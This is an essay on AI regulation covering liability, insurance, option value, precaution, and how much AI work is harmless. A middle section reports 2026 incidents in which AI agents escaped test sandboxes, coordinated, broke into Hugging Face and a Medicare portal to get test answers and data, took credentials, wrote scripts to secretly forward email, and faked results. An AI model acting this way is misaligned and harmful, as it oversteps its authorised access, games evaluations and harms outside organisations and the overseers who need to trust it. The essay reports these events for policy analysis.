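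Liability has advantages over detailed safety rules. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and an agency can't require a method that doesn't exist. A company that expects to pay for its risks has a reason to look for one. A jury also estimates the danger after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it has more evidence than a regulator had before release. Weil responds to the concern that strict liability would hold back useful products by arguing that it discourages a project only when the risks exceed the benefits. Weil adds that government can subsidise valuable research directly instead of letting companies impose risks on other people.

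American courts would find it hard to award these punitive damages. They usually require malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards that are many times the compensation. In Weil's example, the ratio is 200 to 1. He thinks state courts could change the doctrine, but he prefers legislation because companies need to know the rules before the first case.

The more serious problem is that the method depends on near misses. Suppose only one in ten deployments this dangerous leads to a small accident and a successful lawsuit. By Shavell's rule for missed cases, the court would have to award $20 billion instead of $2 billion to give companies the right incentive. If only one in a thousand does, the award would have to be $2 trillion, and the company is judgment-proof again. Weil concedes that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect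 that. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that small accidents correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that punitive damages for them would give companies only a noisy signal about what to fix.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more required for more dangerous models. A developer couldn't deploy a model without persuading an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital. Weil admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid". In practice it is a licence issued by an insurer, which is a form of ex ante regulation. He also thinks frontier companies may need security rules against hacking by foreign states, and that open-weight models may need direct regulation. One reason is that liability can't cover some of the harm. If Meta releases a model that helps Chinese labs catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out something dangerous,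 no court will hold Meta liable for the resulting harm.

It is unclear whether insurers could make AI safer. Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once someone else bears their losses, so it helps only if insurers' inspections and pricing outweigh that effect. Trout thinks they could if the law required a few major developers to insure against catastrophes with a specialised insurer, preferably one they owned jointly. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a mandate. In an earlier paper on nuclear power, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout wrote that he was not claiming insurance could fully substitute for regulation.

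Government could cover whatever private insurers won't, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability can also hurt the people it protects if it makes their own insurance much more expensive. Better liability law looks worth having for frontier AI. But its leading advocate would combine it with mandatory insurance and some direct rules, so his argument is a poor defence of no regulation.

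### Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

Lawsuits and most learning by trial and error come after the harm. This matters less when people can undo a mistake. A company can withdraw a hosted model, but it can't take back weights it has published.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a model now instead of in three months is worth $100 million. There is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause $50 billion of harm, and three months of testing would reveal it. The expected loss from releasing now is $500 million, so the company should wait. If the company could withdraw the model after the first $1 billion of harm, the expected loss would be only $10 million and it should release now, even though the flaw is just as likely. Economists use "option value" to mean the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

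*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a model of a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster does damage in every sector using the new technology, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it.

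Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one is coming. If μ is that probability and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser misuse as well. They set λ at 5%, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

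A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output outweighs the expected loss. In their numerical example, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition comes to

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The discount rate ρ, which converts future losses into present value, is 4%. η is the chance that a sector can't switch back, set at one half, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output with the new technology. The left side is this year's gain. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

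If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, then in year 20 the new one produces about 13% more, and the yearly chance of being trapped is about 0.2%. In a sector where a disaster would do damage equal to output, being trapped means losing everything the old technology would have produced, worth 50 years of output at present value. The expected loss is about 11% of a year's output, less than the 13% gain, so the sector should adopt. In a sector where the damage would be twice output, the expected loss is about 27%, so it should wait. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

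If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress makes the potential damage grow faster, and it means a short delay gives up a smaller share of the benefits still to come. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies adopt too early in this model because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to use it. A tax could correct this if each sector's rate equaled the expected damage that its companies ignore. If government can't set such a tax, it can let the less dangerous sectors adopt when they choose and make the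 others wait until a disaster looks less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that at least one such policy is always better than no regulation, provided every company ignores some of the damage.

The proof assumes that somebody knows roughly which sectors are dangerous. It also concerns adoption, so it supports rules on use more directly than rules on development. And it assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, as Thierer argues, waiting is less valuable, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption in a few sectors might then make sense as an experiment. Another assumption works in the opposite direction. The proof treats every year without a disaster as reassurance about the same possible disaster, but an accident-free year with one frontier model is little evidence about a successor with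 new capabilities. The 40 and 60 years are illustrations and shouldn't be read as a schedule. The conclusion that carries over to frontier development is that delay is most valuable before irreversible steps.

Rules can be hard to reverse too. If Thierer is right that bad regulations tend to stay in force, legislators have a reason to make rules easier to reverse, for instance by letting a rule expire unless they renew it.

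### Precaution has victims too

The precautionary principle turns concern about irreversible harm into a legal standard. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on environment and development, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. Stronger versions of the principle would stop an activity until someone proves it safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. If a regulator delays a hospital classifier for a year, and the classifier would have caught 200 cancers in time, the delay harms those patients. A principle that forbids every serious risk would forbid both releasing the classifier and delaying it. People tend to overlook the harm from delay because hardly anyone knows which patients a missing product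 would have saved, whereas the victims of a bad product can be identified and can sue.

This is a strong objection to making all AI developers prove safety first, but a much weaker one to a short test for a few frontier models. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Sunstein himself doesn't insist on full cost-benefit analysis where there is a risk of catastrophic damage, and asks only that regulators choose the least costly means of achieving their ends. That requirement would rule out a ban on training if a testing duty removed just as much risk for a hundredth of the cost. It doesn't tell a government how much risk to remove, or whether the testing duty is worth its cost. To decide that, the government still needs at least a rough estimate of p, r and L, and it should count the delayed cancer diagnoses in c.

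### Does doing nothing require confidence?

Sotala and Yampolskiy put the burden on those who would do nothing. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. They argue that completely ignoring its risks would seem to require a confident belief in at least one of four propositions:

1. AGI is very remote.
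2. AGI poses no major risk even if someone creates it.
3. Very little effective work can be done at this stage.
4. It would not matter if AGI destroyed humanity.

They find none of these believable enough. Experts disagree so much about when AGI will arrive that nobody should be confident it is far off. They also think that many kinds of AI would seek resources and resist shutdown because doing so helps with almost any goal, that useful research can begin now, and that much about humanity is worth preserving.

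The first two propositions on the list make p in the inequality small, the third makes r small and the fourth makes L small, but none makes c large. Yet Sotala and Yampolskiy say earlier in the same survey that doing nothing could be reasonable if the proposals seemed too expensive. Many opponents of regulation give cost as their main reason, so the list needs a fifth proposition about it.

A person can also have moderate doubts about several of the propositions without being confident in any. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is close enough to matter, a 30% chance that it would then be a major danger, and a 30% chance that work done now would help. Multiplying these gives a 4.5% chance that work done now would make a difference. That might be a good reason to reject an expensive law, but it isn't a good reason to ignore the problem when the loss could be human extinction.

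Sotala and Yampolskiy compare the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids. Even on a high estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact every 100,000 years, the chance of one in the next century is under 0.1%, yet most people think the subject is worth studying. Building a telescope is a sensible response to a risk like that, and it takes attention and some public money but no new rules.

McGinnis shows that the same is true for AI. He took the danger seriously enough to want a government research programme, so he accepted none of the four propositions, yet he still opposed regulation. The argument therefore establishes that AI risk deserves attention. Anyone arguing for regulation also has to show that a particular rule would reduce the risk enough to outweigh the rule's drawbacks, and that liability and research funding wouldn't do as well on their own.

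Showing that AGI is remote would not be enough to justify having no regulation, either. A model that is useless at most human jobs could still help an amateur make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. Developers also hold much of the evidence about their models, so even a policy of watching and waiting may need a law that makes them share it.

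## What harm has AI development caused so far?

In 2026, AI models harmed outsiders while their developers were still training or testing them. The damage was tiny compared with the trillion-dollar disasters in the calculations above, but these real cases give some idea of how such harm starts, who notices it, and how long a company takes to tell the people affected.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

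In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. To measure their full ability, it switched off some of its usual safeguards and ran the models on test machines that weren't supposed to reach the internet. Many copies of the models reached it anyway. They left each other messages, divided up the work and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main intruder was a research model that the company never planned to release, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

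The intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its platform, but it had to rebuild machines, replace keys, bring in forensic specialists and report the intrusion to the police. OpenAI later said that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. It said the agents had also used four accounts at other online services and taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

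Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. Accounts of how OpenAI found out differ. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison (2026), draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, and its version makes both accounts partly right. In that version, an internal investigation found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and OpenAI learned who was behind the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel them and heard that it already had.

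Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one internal team saw agents reach the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in shared infrastructure, but the managers who dealt with it didn't understand what that team had seen. They repaired the system and restarted the tests.

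### Anthropic's three cases and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found. A contractor's test environment had live internet access, though both Anthropic and the contractor believed it was off, and Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. One model took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour and captured a security firm's credentials. The third broke into a company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

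Anthropic considers these cases closer to operational failures than to misalignment (AI behaviour that its developers didn't intend). That seems fair for the third model, but less so for the first, which kept attacking after it recognised that the company was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved non-public data, read some program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. When the company finally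 reported the breach, it wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office heard after nine days.

| Case | Break-in | Developer found it | Developer told the victim | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | By July 21 | July 16 from the victim, July 21 from OpenAI |
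| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 27, reaching two of the three | July 30 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | Late September |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. It also reports that the company had by then warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

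The total number of incidents is uncertain. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases in which agents from several major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The two lists may well overlap, and some entries are minor. In one case OpenAI disclosed in November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control'*). Others were serious,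 and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, writes that the company rated two of the four "critical" and took months to discover or disclose them.

### Which rules would have applied

Some of these models also had public versions, but in every case the developer was running its own copy, for its own purposes, without the safeguards it gives customers. A rule on products applies when a company puts something on the market, but these copies weren't on the market and Hugging Face wasn't a customer. A rule on how hospitals or employers use AI wouldn't have applied to anyone involved.

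A use rule could be broadened to apply to anyone who gives an agent access to the open internet. That would have covered the Medicare case, since OpenAI was using an agent to research medical spending. It would have missed the Hugging Face case unless it also covered agents that their developer believes are offline. But then it would govern how developers contain their unreleased models, which would make it a development rule.

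General law did apply. On November 16, California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition law and public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up any profits from unsafe practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*). No court has ruled on the case yet.

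The state also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the $500,000-plus that OpenAI says it spends each day searching its records for further incidents. A court might count more violations, and an order to give up profits could cost far more, but the penalties alone would hardly change a frontier company's plans.

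These cases also bear on Weil's proposal to make companies pay for catastrophic risks through lawsuits over small accidents. The proposal depends on near misses being common, and there were plenty in 2026. It also depends on victims knowing that they have a claim. Hugging Face had the skill to catch its intruder, but Services Australia and the two companies that Anthropic reached learned of their intruders from the developer.

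### How reassuring is the small scale?

None of these incidents came close to the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that recent US bills treat as catastrophic. The victims lost some data, some credentials and a lot of staff time.

Hugging Face's defence also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. Its security staff used AI to detect the attack and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that usually takes days. They first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the attack data, and then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. A law keeping capable open-weight models off the market might have left them without that option.

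Still, a run of small incidents is weak evidence about the chance of a large one. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in n similar trials, one can be about 95% confident that its chance per trial is below 3/n. With 80 incidents and no disaster, that puts the chance of disaster per incident below 3.75%. At 80 incidents a year, this limit would allow an average of three disasters a year, so it is not reassuring. The frontier rule in the previous section was worth its cost if the yearly chance of disaster exceeded one in 2,000. It would take about 480,000 incidents without a disaster to show from the record alone that the chance was lower than that.

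The same arithmetic gives no reason to think the risk is high. The agents' abilities and goals are a better guide. They got into the production systems of companies that know a lot about security, and what they happened to be looking for was test answers and spending statistics. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the Hindustan Times article, thinks similar losses of control could easily occur in financial markets, where a few hours of unauthorised activity could cost far more.

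### Can companies restrain themselves?

Developers voluntarily took several safety measures in 2026. OpenAI restricted access to the research model behind the Hugging Face attack and delayed its most advanced training runs. It also let outside investigators work on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where its text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. By September, OpenAI was publishing incident reports under its own disclosure framework, starting with six cases described in Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety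 Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident database, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authority. Holding back a finished product is expensive, and no federal agency had the power to require it. A company can also stop a training run in an afternoon, while a regulator would first have to learn of the problem.

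But the September pause followed a summer of repairs and delays that were supposed to have fixed the problem, and OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. It was also much slower to disclose a breach when the victim didn't already know. It went public within a day or so of linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had already announced. Medicare was unaware of its breach, and OpenAI waited at least four weeks to disclose it after recording it internally. Anthropic's victims were also unaware, but Anthropic took only three days to contact them and six to publish.

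Voluntary pauses are also least likely when companies feel the most pressure to cut corners. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. There is a respectable reason for this, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every company adopted the same policy, at most one of them would pause, and in a close race none would.

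On September 29, 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

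The accord has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI let in four outside assessors, including METR, and said their work supported its commitments under the accord. They can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, which is more than most laws would let an inspector see. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. A statutory inspector would probably face similar limits, but the company couldn't end the inspection if it became embarrassing.

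AI companies did restrain themselves voluntarily in 2026, and that was worthwhile. But voluntary restraint is a poor substitute for law, mainly because it depends on each company's goodwill and competitive position. The accord doesn't bind developers that never signed it, and signatories can leave.

### How much evidence should come first?

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that AI policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks and of which measures reduce them, and that this understanding is still limited. It calls for researchers to study marginal risk, developers to disclose more about how they build models, and someone to monitor harm after release. It also calls for policymakers to decide in advance which findings should trigger which responses.

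Casper and colleagues, whose paper described Microsoft's threatening chatbot, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. Companies that could collect evidence about AI may prefer not to, so the first aim of regulation should be to produce it. The paper sets out 15 such goals, including independent risk assessments, reports on what happens after release and protection for whistleblowers.

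The two groups disagree less than they seem to, since both want developers to disclose more. They differ over what government should do while the evidence is missing. Bommasani and his co-authors worry more about adopting a useless or harmful rule, while the greater concern for Casper and colleagues is a delay that benefits the industry.

The events of 2026 mostly support Casper and colleagues. Although companies published an enormous amount voluntarily, much of it goes back to Hugging Face catching an intruder. That put pressure on OpenAI, whose announcement led Anthropic to search its own files. OpenAI found the Australian breaches in the review that followed. If Hugging Face's security had been a little worse, all of these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

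The search is also expensive. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at $500,000 a day, and a full year would cost more than $180 million. A lawsuit against OpenAI already cites the incidents it reported. A rival that never searched would have nothing to report and would look safer. A legal duty to search would remove that advantage, and some companies might accept the duty for that reason. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which the government there is considering.

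Bommasani and his co-authors do have a good point about more demanding rules. During tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models breached three organisations. Before 2026, many people who wanted to regulate frontier AI were asking for more of these tests. A law that required every frontier company to run them, but didn't require the test machines to be secure, might have led to more break-ins. Legislators who had read OpenAI's August report would have known to regulate the test machines as well.

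## How much AI work is harmless?

OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible for the break-ins described above. Over the same period, a huge number of other people trained or adapted AI models without any such incident. Supporters and opponents of regulation generally agree that most AI development is harmless. They are probably right, but the claim is hard to test without first deciding what to count and which harms matter.

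"Harmless" could mean free of catastrophic risk, as recent US bills define it, or free of any serious harm to anyone. A racially biased hiring model is harmless only in the first sense. The harmless share also depends on whether one counts models, projects, developers, products or money, because a single frontier model can run inside thousands of products.

### Counting models

GitHub, a code-sharing site, held about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Most were personal or experimental, and only about 207,000 had ten or more stars, which users give to projects they like. People also uploaded about 2.3 million models to Hugging Face between 2022 and 2025. The two figures overlap, and both presumably include many copies and abandoned class projects.

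Very large models are rare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found 33 models that developers had probably trained with at least 10^25 operations, the point at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". People had uploaded about 70,000 times as many models to Hugging Face. The 33 models came from 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and ByteDance. Epoch estimated that only two of them took more than 10^26 operations to train, the figure in the American laws.

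Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were over the 10^25 line. When a company publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. For models whose compute is known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It would have put one model, Qwen-2.5 72B, over the line when it was actually below. Errors of this size might double the count of 33 models, but they wouldn't increase it a thousandfold.

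The list stops in mid-2025, and the number has certainly grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). It assumes that 30% to 40% of the projected computing power for AI will go into training released models, and that this share will be divided among models of different sizes as it was from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030, with about 60 in its low scenario for 2030 and more than 500 in its high one.

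Both forecasts leave out models that companies never reveal. This omission matters because the main model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Still, even 500 models would be a very small fraction of the millions that people build.

If only very large models can cause a catastrophe, well over 99.9% of models are harmless in that sense. But size may be an imperfect guide to danger. Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none, so a biology model that helped someone design a pathogen would be among the millions counted as harmless. Some models above that threshold also seem fairly safe. Epoch AI's list includes the video generator Sora and the original GPT-4, which has been available since 2023 without causing any known catastrophe.

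### Counting systems in use

The best-known figures for less extreme harm come from the EU, whose AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which accompanied the draft law, estimated that 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk. But in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, called the draft's definition of high risk expansive and asked for a substitute assessment.

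appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, tested the estimate on 106 systems from ten business departments. The researchers judged 19 of them (18%) high-risk and 44 (42%) low-risk. One might have been illegal. They couldn't classify the remaining 42, or 40%, because the draft was too vague. For example, the law treats some systems used on behalf of the police as high-risk, and it was unclear whether that included a company's fraud detection software if the law obliged the company to look for fraud.

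The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Risk varied widely by department. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, while 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven out of ten were unclear.

After talking to EU institutions, appliedAI thought most of the systems whose risk class was unclear could turn out to be low-risk. It also expected companies to treat them as high-risk to be safe. If both predictions are right, the law would require extra work on roughly a fifth of the systems studied, but companies would do it for more than half. That is a good argument for drafting the law more clearly, whatever one thinks of the duties themselves.

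The 18% figure doesn't refute the Commission's estimate. With only 106 systems, chance alone could move the result by about seven percentage points either way, so even a random sample could show 18% when the true share was 11%. The actual sample came from a public library of examples and left out most AI built into products or specific to one industry. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* also notes that the classifications ignore a filter in the final law that removes some systems from the high-risk class.

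*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger study by the appliedAI Institute, used the law as passed. Researchers had a language model classify 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups, and lawyers then reviewed the results. Of the 559 start-ups that could be classified, 25% had at least one high-risk use, 26% only had to meet transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and 48% were low-risk. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate doesn't apply to German AI start-ups.

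That conclusion goes too far, because the Commission counted applications, while the institute counted companies by their riskiest application. In the institute's count, a start-up with one hiring tool and three harmless products is high-risk. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, those uses would make up just under 6% of the 2,451, within the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, since a company that makes one hiring tool may well make another.

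These percentages are a poor measure of catastrophic risk. They count programs like those used to sort job applications, but the Commission's estimate had no obvious place for a general-purpose model that can both write poems and break into networks.

### The same work in other units

The share of AI work that looks worrying depends on the unit.

| What is counted | Group singled out | Share of the total |
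|---|---|---|
| Models | 33 above 10^25 operations (Epoch AI), against 2.3 million uploads | About 0.001% |
| AI applications | High-risk under the EU draft (European Commission) | 5–15% |
| Business systems | High-risk under the EU draft (appliedAI) | 18–58% |
| German AI start-ups | At least one high-risk use (appliedAI Institute) | 25% |
| Hugging Face downloads | The 200 most popular models each week (Stanford HAI) | About 50% |
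| Training compute in 2023 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest (Kumar and Manning) | About 90% |

The compute figure covers only well-known models, but adding small ones would hardly change it. A million leaf classifiers at 10^18 operations each would use 10^24, one-fiftieth of what Google used for Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023. Spending on training is probably about as concentrated, since most of the money pays for computing. So a rule could cover most of the world's training compute and exempt nearly every developer.

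Counting users gives another answer, but popular models aren't necessarily dangerous. In 2022, more than half the downloads of top Hugging Face models were of tools for classifying text or converting it into numbers for searching. A flaw in a popular model can still affect millions of people at once, so the number of users matters for harms such as bad medical advice. User numbers are much less useful for deciding which models could break out of a test, because an unreleased model has no customers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing between thresholds such as compute and users.

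### Averages and worst cases

Even a correct count of harmless models can mislead, because a low average can hide a few dangerous ones. If 30 models out of two million each carried $100 million of expected damage a year and the rest carried none, the average would be $1,500 per model, too little to justify requiring even a short form for each one.

The count also leaves out what a model can do when combined with other tools. A model that writes code, a program that runs the code and an internet connection are each ordinary, but together they make an agent that could attack a server. Kumar and Manning note that their forecasts leave out companies that adapt someone else's model, for example by building software around it, although the law may apply to those companies too.

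This is a good reason to test the assembled system as well as its parts, but not to regulate every part. The leaf classifier would add nothing to an agent that attacks servers, and whoever assembles such an agent is much better placed to test it than the people who wrote its parts.

### Will small developers catch up?

The most serious doubt is about the future. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, the harmless majority will shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will end up with models nearly as good as the leaders'. Their argument starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. One published estimate of how loss L falls with training compute C is

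L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining distance to the floor, so each gain is smaller than the last.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and increases spending about 3.6-fold every year. For both, better chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year, and the leader's grows about fourteenfold.

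With these numbers, the gap in loss widens to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then starts to close because the leader has less and less room to improve. After ten years the gap is about 0.09, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much.

Capabilities may not converge like this, for several reasons. The argument assumes that models only learn to imitate a fixed body of text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds when reinforcement learning teaches models new skills. They also find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks where several steps all have to go right, and breaking into a network is such a task. In their data, the best models among those that cost about the same to run have come very close to the best overall, but the gap seemed to be constant or growing when they used model size as a rough stand-in for training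 compute.

But a small developer becomes dangerous once it can build a model that does great damage, even if it still trails the leaders, and costs are falling fast enough to make that plausible. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues assume, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost $5 million in about three and a half years and $500,000 in about five. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model to copy a large one. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that this passes on much of the large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

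The number of dangerous models depends partly on whether defences keep up. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year through 2028 to be within a factor of ten of the largest. If a model is dangerous only while it is ahead of the defences, as may be true of models that find software flaws companies can patch, the number of dangerous models might stay about that low. But if a model is dangerous as soon as it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the number will grow every year and eventually include models from university laboratories. In that case, a rule that covered only a dozen large companies would work for a few years at most, and governments would need to spend those years building defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

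## Is it enough to regulate how AI is used?

If capable models keep getting cheaper to build, more people will be able to develop them, and rules aimed at developers will become harder to enforce. One response is to regulate only how people use the finished models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), by Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, makes the best-known case for this. It responds to a proposal by Anderljung and colleagues for safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier developers.

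Howard argues that a model only takes in numbers and returns other numbers, and has no effect on the world until somebody connects it to a system that can act. He concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He also compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can make any of them work only for good purposes. When someone writes a blackmail letter, the law punishes the blackmailer and doesn't expect the paper maker to have prevented it.

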